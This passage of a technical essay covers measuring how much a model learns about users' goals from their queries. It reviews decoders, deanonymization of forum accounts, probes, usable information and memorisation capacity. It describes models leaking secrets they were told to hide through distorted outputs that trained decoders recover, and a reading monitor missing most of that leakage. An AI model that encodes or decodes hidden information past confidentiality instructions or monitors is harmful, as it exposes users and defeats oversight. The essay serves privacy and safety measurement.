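If a decoder gave the true goal a probability of 99% every time, a thousand test sessions, instead of a million, would therefore be enough to certify a leakage of at least 18.8 bits. McAllester and Stratos note that bounds like this one, for particular kinds of distribution, may not be subject to their limits.

A safety case usually needs the opposite guarantee, an upper bound on the number of bits leaked. The developer would have to show that at least some minimum uncertainty remains for any reader, however clever. McAllester and Stratos describe lower bounds on entropy as "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence" and aren't surprised that such proofs are infeasible.

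Short menus are an exception. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives intervals that hold for any finite table and any number of samples, and the upper end of such an interval is a real upper bound. But larger tables need more samples to estimate their entries accurately, so this doesn't help with free text.

Leaks that occur in only a few sessions are the hardest to rule out. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 sessions with 20-bit goals and none reveals anything, even to a perfect decoder. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of sessions could still reveal the goal completely. A leak of that size would multiply the solver's chance of naming the goal by about 3,100, a min-entropy leakage of 11.6 bits. Lowering this limit to 1 bit would take about three million sessions without a leak. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues warned that sampling is poorly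 suited to any measure that treats a tiny chance of total loss as much worse than no loss.

### Newer estimators

Several estimators from 2025 make better use of small samples. *MIST* (2025) trains a neural network on many distributions with known mutual information, so that it can estimate mutual information directly from a new dataset. It needs roughly half as many samples as an older nearest-neighbour method and can also predict its margin of error. It tends to overestimate mutual information when there are many dimensions and few samples, so its estimate isn't a safe lower bound.

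Abdelaleem and Martini (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, add consistency checks, bias correction and confidence intervals to existing neural estimators. They got reliable results on artificial data with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples, but say that no estimator is accurate in every case. *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) describes a trade-off between two estimators: MINE, whose estimates vary a lot, and InfoNCE, whose estimates vary less but are too low for large leaks. It proposes another estimator for short coded messages.

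A query stream would first have to be turned into numbers, which can lose information about the goal. Another option is to estimate the leakage with language models. McAllester and Stratos measured how many bits a model needed to predict a text with and without a related one, and took the difference. They estimated that English sentences and their German translations share 55 bits. For randomly shuffled pairs, which share nothing, the estimate was −2.6 bits, so the method can be off by at least a few bits. The difference is also not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true value.

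### A protocol for query streams

For free text, training a decoder seems the most practical choice, because its result has a clear meaning. A developer could run the test as follows.

1. Choose a list of goals that the solver would act on differently, and use a random draw to assign one to each participant.
2. Collect whole sessions. Each participant pursues the goal through the real interface and receives the solver's real answers, since those answers affect what people send next. The draw should also spread every goal across days and recruiting sources. In the Mixminion tests, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues randomised the order of their trials for the same reason, so that outside conditions would affect all of them equally.
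3. Split the data by person. Twenty problems from one participant aren't twenty independent samples, so each participant counts once and belongs to either the training set or the test set.
4. Train the decoder on complete streams, including the order and timing of the problems if the solver can see them.
5. Settle on one decoder using only the training participants, then run it once on the test participants.
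6. Report the result with its interval, the list of goals, the type of decoder and the number of people.

If there are eight equally likely goals and the decoder names the right one for 90 of 200 test participants, its accuracy is 45%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 52%. The chance of guessing the goal without seeing the problems is 12.5%, so the min-entropy leakage is 1.85 bits, with an interval from 1.6 to 2.1. The developer can claim that at least 1.6 bits leak, but the interval applies only to this decoder, and a better one might extract all 3 bits needed to identify the goal.

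Two further checks take little work. The first is to shuffle the goals among the participants and repeat the whole procedure. The decoder's accuracy should fall back to 12.5%, and if it doesn't, information is passing between the training and test sets. The second is to retrain on half of the training data to see whether accuracy still rises with more data. If it does, more participants would probably reveal a larger leak.

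### Misleading results

A language model can simulate thousands of users for little money, but a lower bound on leakage from simulated users isn't a lower bound for real ones. A model told to act as a vaccine researcher has the word "vaccine" in its instructions and may drop hints that a real researcher wouldn't. Copies of one model also tend to write alike, so a decoder trained and tested on them can learn their shared habits and score much higher than it would with people. The estimate can also be too low, because real researchers have years of jargon and half-finished projects that no simulation includes.

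Data from paid participants has a milder version of the same problem, because the participants are pursuing a goal that somebody gave them. Testing the decoder on even a few real sessions would help, although with 50 sessions an accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

If the same person's problems appear in both the training and test sets, the decoder may learn to recognise the writer instead of the goal. Each participant has only one goal, so recognising the writer is enough to predict the goal correctly, and the result will look like a serious leak.

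Trying many decoders on the same test participants and reporting only the best one also inflates the leakage estimate. With 200 participants and eight goals, a decoder that guesses at random will be right 12.5% of the time on average, but the best of 20 such decoders will be right about 17% of the time. This would suggest a leakage of 0.4 bits where there is none.

A low score may only mean that the decoder is weak. The developer can test this by planting a clue, such as an unusual constant in a tenth of the streams for one goal, and checking that the decoder finds it. The best decoder to try is probably the solver itself, or the strongest model available, because it brings the same kind of background knowledge to the problems. A decoder that finds every planted clue may still miss clues that the developer didn't think to test.

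## Experiments with language models

Researchers have tested how well language models guess facts about people from what those people write or search for. Most papers report accuracy rather than bits. To convert accuracy into min-entropy leakage, we also need a baseline, the success rate of an observer who guesses without seeing the text or searches. Many papers omit this baseline, and without it a high accuracy could mean several bits of leakage or none.

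### What ordinary text reveals about its writer

In 2023, Staab and colleagues had language models guess personal details about Reddit users from their comments. According to *SPARC* (2026), which studies the same risk in transcribed speech, the 2023 study used 520 real profiles labelled by hand with eight attributes, and the models didn't need to have memorised the profiles in training. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses an adapted version of the 2023 prompt, in which the model reasons through one author's comments and then gives its three best guesses. Allowing three guesses raises the baseline. If an attribute has ten equally likely values, three different random guesses will include the right one 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a single guess.

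Publishing real profiles would expose their owners, so later researchers built SynthPAI, a public test set in which language models write comments as invented people. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reached an average accuracy of 86.7% on SynthPAI's eight attributes and 84.6% on another test set, PANDORA. The system also identifies the posts behind more than 98% of its guesses, which would help anyone who wants to delete only the revealing ones. But an average over eight attributes can't be converted into bits of leakage, because leakage depends on how many values each attribute has. An accuracy of 86.7% would mean 0.8 bits for an attribute with two equally likely values and 5.4 bits for one with 50.

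*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) found that language models beat human guessers on profiles with twelve attributes. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that the usual test data is clean and deliberately contains sensitive information. Real activity is noisier, so results like these may overstate the risk from everyday writing.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. These people had linked to their profiles from their accounts, so the correct matches were known. A language model first removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts. The system then summarised everyone's posts, picked the 100 most similar accounts for each person from about 89,000, and had language models choose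 one and check it. With its confidence threshold set so that 90% of its answers were right, it found the correct account for 55% of the people.

The conversion takes four steps:

1. Before reading anything, an observer picks the right account with probability 1/89,000.
2. Afterwards, the probability is at least 0.55.
3. The ratio is 0.55 × 89,000 = 48,950.
4. The base-2 logarithm of 48,950 is 15.6, so the text leaks at least 15.6 bits.

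Identifying the account with certainty would take log₂89,000, or 16.4 bits. The 15.6 bits are a lower bound for these people because the system sometimes declined to answer, and a forced guess could only have helped. The bound may not hold for other people, because someone who links a forum account to their professional profile probably isn't trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues warn that this could inflate the success rate.

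An older method, which compares attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of the people. That success rate still corresponds to 12.1 bits, about three-quarters of the bits needed to identify someone. Anyone who reads "12 of 16 bits" as "mostly identified" would therefore be badly misled.

The size of the candidate pool also matters. In every row of the table, the system's answers are right 90% of the time. The last two rows are the researchers' projections.

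| Accounts to choose from | People matched correctly | Min-entropy leakage | Bits needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 89,000 | 55% | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| 1 million (projected) | 45% | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| 100 million (projected) | 27% | 24.7 | 26.6 |

Leakage rises down the table while the success rate falls. The gap between the last two columns better indicates how exposed a person is, because it depends only on the success rate.

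Leakage also grows with the amount of text. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's posts in a general film forum on Reddit with their posts in smaller film forums, from a pool of 9,781 people. They identified 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. If everyone in the pool is equally likely at the start, leakage rises from 8.2 bits to 12.2.

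### Looking inside the model

A model may work out something about its user without mentioning it. To detect this, researchers use a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from the numbers a model computes internally while it reads. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes for the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of people talking to the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. The researchers ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probe on the model's internal state at that point. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. They generally did better in the model's later layers, which the researchers took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text.

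Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the published probe results for Llama-2-Chat with a classifier that only counts short runs of words and characters in the conversation. The classifier was between 92% and 98% accurate, and all the probe results fell within its margin of error. Going from 92% to 98% would add only 0.09 bits of information. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with known attributes, and the conversations were meant to reveal those attributes. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations from one model and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so part of its success came from one model's writing habits. Garg concludes that the probe results neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its users internally.

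A developer could run the same check on a solver by training a classifier on the problems and a probe on the solver's internal state. The state can't contain more information about the user than the problems and the solver's background knowledge supply. But if the probe predicted users' goals much better than the classifier, the solver would have made faint clues in the problems easier to extract.

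*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a more detailed method, which traces the individual neurons behind a model's guess about a user's gender, country, occupation or religion. In its experiment, the user mentions one fact and asks for a biographical summary box, which forces the model to guess the rest. A solver working on an equation isn't asked to describe the user, so the method can trace a guess the solver makes but doesn't measure how often it would make one unprompted.

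### What a stream of searches reveals

An observer of a research agent, like a solver, sees a series of requests. In *MosaicLeaks*, the observer is a language model that reads the agent's web searches. It is allowed two guesses at the research question for every step of the task, and a judge model compares its guesses with the real question. The observer worked out the question in 25% to 54% of runs, depending on which of six models ran the agent.

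These figures have no baseline. All the test tasks concern one company, so an observer might get some questions right without reading any searches. For an agent running on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the observer succeeded 51.1% of the time. That success rate would correspond to 5.7 bits if the observer succeeded 1% of the time without the searches, but only 1.4 bits if it succeeded 20% of the time. Giving the observer searches from a different task would be an easy way to measure the baseline.

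Comparisons between agents don't need the baseline, because the tasks and the observer are the same and the chance of a blind guess cancels out. Training the Qwen agent only to complete its tasks raised the observer's success from 51.1% to 63.5%, an increase of log₂(63.5/51.1), or 0.3 bits. Training that also penalised leaks cut it to 24.2%, 1.1 bits below the original agent. For this more private agent, the content of the searches mattered more than their number. It made more searches than the original agent, 5.1 per task instead of 3.8, but named the company in 17% of them instead of 43%.

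Replacing the observer and judge with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, raised the measured leakage of private company facts from 38% of runs to 52% on the same 100 tasks. Either the stronger observer found clues the weaker one had missed or the new judge was more lenient. If the first explanation is right, this is another example of a decoder giving only a lower bound on leakage.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* tested how well a language model, given five worked examples, could reconstruct 20 users' requests from the websites their agents visited. GPT-4 graded each reconstruction from 0 to 1, and the average score for capturing what the user wanted to do was 0.77.

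These scores are payoffs between 0 and 1, so a gain function can represent them. The study doesn't report a baseline score for an observer who sees no sites, but it does report a score of 0.345 for an observer who saw only 2% of them, about one or two per request. If blind guesses do no better than that, seeing the full list of sites leaks at least log₂(0.77/0.345), or about 1.2 bits. This estimate is rough because there were only 20 requests.

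The order of the sites seems to have helped the observer little. In one defence, the agent also ran a decoy request and mixed the decoy's sites with the real ones. The observer scored 0.61 when each request's sites stayed in their original order and 0.725 when the researchers shuffled everything. Shuffling should make the task harder, so the difference is probably noise. But a list of websites is much cruder than a series of dependent problems, so the result is weak evidence about whether order would matter to a solver.

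The same observer also guessed the traits of 35 invented people from a week of their agents' browsing. It scored 0.98 for whether they had health insurance and 0.90 for whether they were military veterans. These high scores could reflect little or no leakage. If nine in ten of the invented people had never served, always answering "no" would score 0.90 with zero leakage. The increase over time is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on this baseline. Between three sessions and seven, the average score for psychological traits rose from 0.48 to 0.56, a gain of 0.2 bits.

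*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an observer who sees even less. The observer uses patterns in encrypted traffic to identify which AI agents a person runs, then infers the person's traits from that list.

### When an assistant that knows the purpose writes the queries

People increasingly let an AI assistant write their requests. Suppose the laboratory has told its assistant not to reveal that the project is a vaccine. Even if the assistant never mentions vaccines to the solver, that information could still affect its wording.

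Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested this with eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a random number in each model's instructions, with an order never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for 20 random four-digit numbers, and trained small language models to guess the secret from the replies. In the basic experiments, they collected ten replies per prompt for each of 1,000 secrets and kept a tenth of the secrets for testing.

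The secrets were random numbers, so the chance of guessing one blindly is known exactly. For a four-digit secret, it is 1 in 10,000. The best attack on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered all four digits 82% of the time, which is 8,200 times the chance rate and amounts to 13.0 bits of leakage out of a possible 13.3. The table gives this and other results for the same model.

| Secret and conditions | Blind guess | Decoder | Min-entropy leakage | Maximum |
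|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, best setting | 1% | 100% | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Four digits, fixed requests | 0.01% | 44% | 12.1 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Four digits, requests that build on digits already recovered | 0.01% | 82% | 13.0 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Four digits, with other numbers in the instructions | 0.01% | 0.3% to 2.2% | 4.9 to 7.8 bits | 13.3 bits |
| One digit, real users' requests, all digits deleted from the replies | 10% | 61% | 2.6 bits | 3.3 bits |

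Reaching 82% requires an observer who can steer the conversation. For instance, after recovering a 7, the observer asks for random numbers that start with 7. A solver that only receives queries can't do this, but one whose answers influence the next query might be able to. Adapting requests to earlier answers added only 0.9 bits for Claude Opus 4.6, and it lowered the success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 44% to 23%.

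For two-digit secrets, the decoder also gives a lower bound on Shannon leakage. The secret starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder's probabilities left 2.06 bits, so at least 4.6 bits leaked. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they left 0.54 bits, so at least 6.1 bits leaked. The best decoders named every test secret correctly for both models, so the decoder was underconfident and these bounds are lower than they could be.

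Fairoze and colleagues tried 18 kinds of request and several decoders, and their headline results are for the most successful combination for each model and length of secret. Chance can't explain an 82% success rate when the odds of guessing correctly are 1 in 10,000, but a typical setting leaks much less than the best one. In a follow-up experiment with two-digit secrets and the standard instructions, the decoder got only 43% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits right. The test with other numbers in the instructions also had a much lower success rate, and it probably resembles real use more closely, since an assistant's instructions usually contain many facts. That test's setup may have been weaker in other ways, because the decoder recovered at most 38% of two-digit secrets even in the simplest version.

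Selecting the best result from many settings matters most when the results are weak. The paper reports that two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, never did worse than chance at protecting secrets of four digits or more. But the decoders identified the first digit of an eight-digit secret more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast seems to have leaked some information. The figure for GPT-5.4 nano was 19%, compared with 10% for a blind guess. With 100 test secrets, the best of 100 independent settings would reach about 18% even if nothing leaked, so the 19% could be luck.

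Fairoze and colleagues think the effort to keep the secret causes the leak. A model told not to reveal 42 avoids writing 42 in lists of random numbers, and a decoder can learn to detect the distortion. The decoder did no better than chance on other numbers in the instructions, which the model had no particular reason to avoid. Several models leaked more when given stronger warnings. The decoder got 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits right when the model was given a long, formal confidentiality policy, but 5% when it was given a one-line request to keep the number private, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers had trained the decoder on different wording, so one trained on the one-line request might have done better. An assistant told firmly to hide a vaccine project might give it away by avoiding anything related to disease, but the experiment didn't test secrets of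 that kind.

The last row of the table shows that the leak also occurs in replies to requests from real chatbot users, not only in lists of random numbers. The researchers deleted every digit from these replies before giving them to the decoder, which still recovered a one-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 in 61% of 80 tests. When they retrained the decoders on shuffled secrets, the success rate fell to chance, as expected.

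In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of 15 memories about one user, such as health conditions and financial events, and had it write routine messages. A trained classifier then predicted whether each memory had been in the selection. It classified 63.8% of the selected memories and 31.9% of the unselected ones as selected. The difference, 0.319, is its *advantage* over random guessing. A language model that only checked the messages for explicit mentions of the memories had an advantage of 0.058.

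Converting an advantage into bits requires knowing how often each memory was present, which the paper doesn't state. If each was present half the time, an advantage of 0.319 raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to (1 + 0.319)/2, or 0.66, which is 0.4 bits of min-entropy leakage. On the same assumption, the model reading for explicit mentions gets 0.08 bits. If each memory was present only one time in ten, "absent" would remain the best guess whatever the classifier's output, and the leakage would be zero.

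This experiment covers one user and one model, but it suggests that a developer who monitors an assistant's queries by having another model read them for mentions of the user's purpose could miss most of what a trained decoder would find. The reading model caught 8.2% of the memories, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. At the same false alarm rate, the trained classifier caught 14.0%.

A solver wouldn't automatically have such a decoder. Fairoze and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of replies whose secrets they already knew, but a solver that sees only its users' queries has no such labels. The estimated cost of training was about $250 for fixed requests and four-digit secrets, and about $5,000 for the adaptive version.

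### The missing experiment

The observers in these studies read forum posts, web searches, lists of websites or an assistant's general writing to infer secrets: identities, personal traits, research questions, memories or random digits. None of the studies measures how much a solver learns about people's goals from purely technical problems.

The closest evidence comes from interviews in which scientists described how they used AI in their work. Anthropic had published the transcripts with some details removed. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent the transcripts of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it correctly identified nine by searching the web, as far as the researchers could verify. Descriptions of research can therefore identify the person doing it. But a scientist's explanation of a project to an interviewer reveals far more about its purpose than an equation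 does, and because the agent searched the whole web, there is no fixed list of candidates from which to calculate how many bits of information the transcripts revealed.

A developer who relied on the existing figures could overestimate or underestimate how much a solver learns about its users. Technical problems contain fewer personal details than forum posts, so a solver would probably learn less about a user's age or income. But a project's purpose shapes the equations themselves, which a user's age seldom does. Running the random-assignment test described earlier with a few hundred technically trained people would give a first answer.

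## Information a limited solver can use

The theorems cover all the information an observer with unlimited time and computing power could find, which can be far more than the particular decoders in the experiments found.

Suppose the laboratory picks two random 130-digit primes and sends the solver only their product. No other pair of primes has that product, so the solver's Shannon uncertainty about them falls to zero and the vulnerability rises to 1. By both measures, the laboratory has fully revealed the primes, but recovering them takes years of computing time, and a solver without that much time knows little more than before.

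### The best predictor in a family

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited observer with a *predictive family* F, the set of predictors an observer could use. A predictor f reads a query y and gives each possible secret x a probability f[y](x). The uncertainty that remains is the average score of the best predictor in the family:

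H_F(X|Y) = min_f average of log₂(1/f[y](x))

H_F(X) is the same quantity when the predictors see no query. *Usable information* is the difference:

I_F(Y → X) = H_F(X) − H_F(X|Y)

If F contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon leakage. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer can always ignore the query, which keeps the average from being negative.

In a small example, the laboratory is equally likely to be working on a battery or a rocket. Its software labels battery problems A and rocket problems B, but in a random quarter of problems it swaps the letters and adds a star to mark the swap. Anyone who reads both the letter and the star knows the purpose, so the Shannon leakage is 1 bit.

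Now take the family of predictors that see only the letter. The best of them gives a probability of 3/4 to the purpose the letter suggests. Its remaining uncertainty is

3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂4 = 0.81 bits,

so the usable information is 0.19 bits. For a single problem the figure can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. A starred problem lowers this reader's probability for the true purpose from 1/2 to 1/4, a loss of 1 bit. The other problems each bring a gain of 0.58 bits, and the average over all of them is 0.19.

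Enlarging a family of predictors never increases its uncertainty, before or after the query, but it can raise or lower the difference between the two, which is the usable information. Suppose 90% of laboratories work on batteries and every query reveals the purpose. Predictors that can only start from even odds gain 1 bit, while predictors that can start from the true odds gain 0.47 bits. Usable information can therefore fall as a solver improves, so a developer should also report the uncertainty that remains after the query.

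### Processing can raise the figure

Suppose another program undoes the swaps and deletes the stars before the solver sees the message. Because the program uses only the original message, the new interface is a refinement of the old one and can't leak more to an unlimited observer. But the usable information rises from 0.19 bits to 1 bit for a solver that reads only letters.

Xu and colleagues give decryption as their example. With unlimited computing power and the public key, an observer could work out a message from its encrypted form, so both carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. But a reader with limited computing power learns almost nothing from the encrypted form and a lot from the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict Shannon's theory, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to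 use.

The interface rankings therefore hold only for a solver that could do the processing itself. A developer who adds software to do a hard step, such as reducing a complicated system of equations to a well-known model of epidemics, should measure the leakage again.

Testing can also give an upper bound on usable information, but not on Shannon leakage in free text. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from samples is within some margin of the true value, and that the margin depends on how flexible the family is. Suppose the family is one solver run with 100 different prompts, each asking it to infer the user's goal, and the solver always gives every goal a probability of at least 1%. If the developer assigns the goals at random and runs 1,000 test sessions, all 100 average scores are within 0.43 bits of their true values at 95% confidence, by a standard formula. If the best prompt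 gains 0.1 bits in the test, none of the 100 gains more than about 0.53 bits on average in sessions like these.

That guarantee covers only those prompts. If the family includes everything the solver could become through further training, the margin may be too wide to be useful. The definition also counts the best predictor in the family, even if no training run would find it.

### Pseudoentropy and epiplexity

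Cryptographers have a version of this idea that covers more readers. A message has at least k bits of *pseudoentropy* if no efficient test can tell it apart from a message with k bits of true entropy. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the message's length, so the definition includes readers that nobody has built yet. A pseudorandom generator might stretch a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy, but no efficient test can tell it apart from a million coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, although modern cryptography depends on them.

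Cryptographers design encryption so that a secret looks as uncertain to an outsider after they see the encrypted message as it did before. Nobody designs differential equations to hide their purpose, and no theorem shows that this purpose is hard to work out.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides what a limited reader sees into structure and apparent randomness. Among programs that run within a time limit, it selects the one that minimizes the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. The program's length is the *epiplexity*, which represents the structure the reader can learn. The average number of bits is the *time-bounded entropy*, which represents the apparent randomness. The output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity, and its time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length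 in bits.

Both quantities depend on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the moves before the final board or the board before the moves. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict, because the model had to work out how the position arose, but the model also learned more structure. The difference disappeared when they trained with little computing power. A solver that trains on its users' queries might learn more from one ordering of the same problems than from another.

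A developer can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a model on the stream and adding up the difference between its prediction error at each step and its final error. If the error falls steadily from 4 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is half a million bits. Nearly all of that information could be about algebra, so epiplexity is a poor measure of what a solver knows about a goal. It does give developers a reason to distrust old tests. Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to grow with computing power in most cases, so a larger model may learn much more from a log even if a smaller one learned very little from it.

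### Readers improve

There is a good argument that only usable information matters for safety, because a solver can't act on a purpose it can't work out. A measure that treats an encrypted message as full disclosure gives a developer no guidance, and the counting bound on free text is nearly as unhelpful. Cryptographers faced the same choice. As Xu and colleagues recount, Shannon saw that perfect secrecy is essentially impossible against an adversary with unlimited computing power, so the field turned to studying adversaries with limited resources.

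However, a limit based on what today's readers can learn from a query no longer holds when readers improve, and a stored query can be read again. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) raises this problem for files encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. If RSA becomes easier to break, someone may be able to read a copy saved today.

Factoring records give some idea of how quickly this can happen. In 1991, RSA Security began publishing products of two large primes as a factoring challenge. The record stood at 250 digits from February 2020 until September 3, 2026, when the engineer Eric Lu announced the factors of the 260-digit RSA-260 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Weis factored a larger number with Anthropic's Claude on September 19 and gives the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). The computing times in the table come from *Is RSA broken?*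 (2026), a website that tracks the records. The last two rows are estimates based on its figures.

| Number | Size | Factored | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 bits | Not yet | About 900 GPU-years |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 bits | Not yet | About a trillion GPU-years |

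The 2026 records came from faster engineering, not new mathematics. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, a member of the team that factored RSA-250 expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation. That would be about 8,100 core-years. Lu used 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU would have done the work of roughly 600 of the older processor cores. Eisele explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs.

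In 2020, a reader commenting under *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) estimated that factoring a 1,024-bit number would cost many millions of dollars, and thought secrets protected by such keys were safe unless they were very valuable to somebody. At 900 GPU-years, the job would now take about five months on 2,048 GPUs, the most that Weis used at once. It may already cost less, since Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a less costly way to factor these keys.

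If the laboratory had hidden its purpose in the factors of an 862-bit product in 2020, a test of any solver available that year would have found practically no usable information about that purpose. But anyone who kept the message could have factored the product six years later and learned the purpose.

The same records also show that a limit based on readers' abilities can last. A laboratory that chose 2,048 bits in 2020 would still have an enormous margin against this method. It could have calculated that margin in advance, because a formula predicts how much more computation the best known method needs as the number gets larger. Nobody has such a formula for inferring a person's purpose from an equation, so a developer who finds little usable information in a query stream can't tell whether the limit will last ten years or only until the next model. *MosaicLeaks* measured more leakage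 with a stronger observer and judge.

Queries written by AI assistants can also become more revealing as the assistants improve. Fairoze and colleagues found that more capable models leaked more about the secrets in their instructions, which they attribute to better instruction-following. Comparisons between companies' models could reflect many other differences, but the researchers also followed one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its training. An observer's remaining uncertainty about the secret fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 bits after the last stage. Upgrading the users' assistant could therefore make a leakage test out of date even if the solver stayed the same.

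### A fixed solver or an archive

Usable information is the better measure for a developer who is about to release one particular solver and can delete the queries after each session. The developer should test the solver itself, with the same tools and computing time it will have in use. A solver that can rent GPUs or pass a problem to another model belongs to a larger family than the same solver working alone. The developer must also repeat the test after changing the solver, its tools or the software that prepares its queries.

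An archive needs a bound that holds for any reader. The counting bound does, and it is small if the archive contains only choices from a short menu, such as field names. The interface rankings also become more dependable as readers improve, because stronger readers are more likely to be able to do the processing themselves.

For an archive of free text, no such bound is small enough to help, and a low usable-information score from this year's solver is a weak reason to keep the archive. If the archive is encrypted, cryptographers can estimate how hard it would be for outsiders to read, but encryption doesn't limit a solver that has the key. Retesting the archive with each new model would show when old queries had begun to reveal users' goals, but someone may have copied them by then.

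## Memory capacity as a ceiling

If a developer trained a solver on users' queries, deleting those queries doesn't erase what the solver learned from them. Training changes the solver's *parameters*, the numbers inside the model that determine its answers, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the solver learned about users. But the total size of the parameters limits how much information about users they can hold.

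If a solver trains on a million problems and keeps only its changed parameters, any information it later has from those problems must come through the parameters, which makes them the middle step of a cascade. A store of n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so by the counting bound it leaks at most n bits about any secret. A million problems of 1,000 tokens each could carry 15.6 billion bits, but a solver that keeps only one kilobyte can retain at most about 8,000 bits about all its users combined.

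A computer usually stores each parameter as 16 or 32 bits. Training may leave much of that capacity unused, so researchers have tried to measure how much information a parameter holds in practice.

### Training on random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris et al. (2025) trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens. These strings have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them.

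The measurement relies on compression, because a model that predicts a text better can encode it in fewer bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to strings of 64 tokens, each with 2,048 possible values. Each token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704, and a model that has never seen the string can't do better on average. If a trained model encodes the string in 200 bits, it has stored 504 bits of it. If the encoding takes more than 704 bits, the amount stored is counted as zero. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 strings that the models had never seen and found less than 0.25 bits of apparent memorisation in each.

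As the researchers add strings, the total number of memorised bits rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. In the 2025 study, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. The study included models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but it measured capacity only on those with about 80,000 to 20 million. Doubling the parameters' precision from 16-bit to 32-bit raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

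Once a model's memory is full, training it on more strings reduces the average amount it can store of each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters has room for about 5,100 of the 704-bit strings. If it trains on 51,000 strings, it can store only about 70 bits of each on average.

For ordinary text, Morris's team distinguished *unintended memorisation*, which is information about the particular training texts, from *generalisation*, which is information about the process that produces such texts. When the text exceeds the model's capacity, unintended memorisation falls and the model begins to generalise. A solver that generalises can still learn about its users' goals, because users' habits are part of the process that produces queries. If half of a company's problems concern batteries, a model that learns this has generalised. Memorisation also falls unevenly. The texts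 that the models memorised most contained rare words, so a user with an unusual specialism may be more exposed than the average user.

The 2025 version of the paper called the change "grokking", a term for generalisation that arrives long after a model has memorised its training data. The conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, leaves the term out of its abstract. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) showed that a model can generalise before its memory capacity is full. The small models in that study learned modular division without delay, even with ample room to memorise the answers. Grokking appeared at roughly the model size where memorising became faster than generalising.

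### Two bits or four

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) had earlier reported a lower figure. It trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates, universities and employers chosen at random, then calculated the smallest number of bits that could account for the models' accuracy. The result was about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

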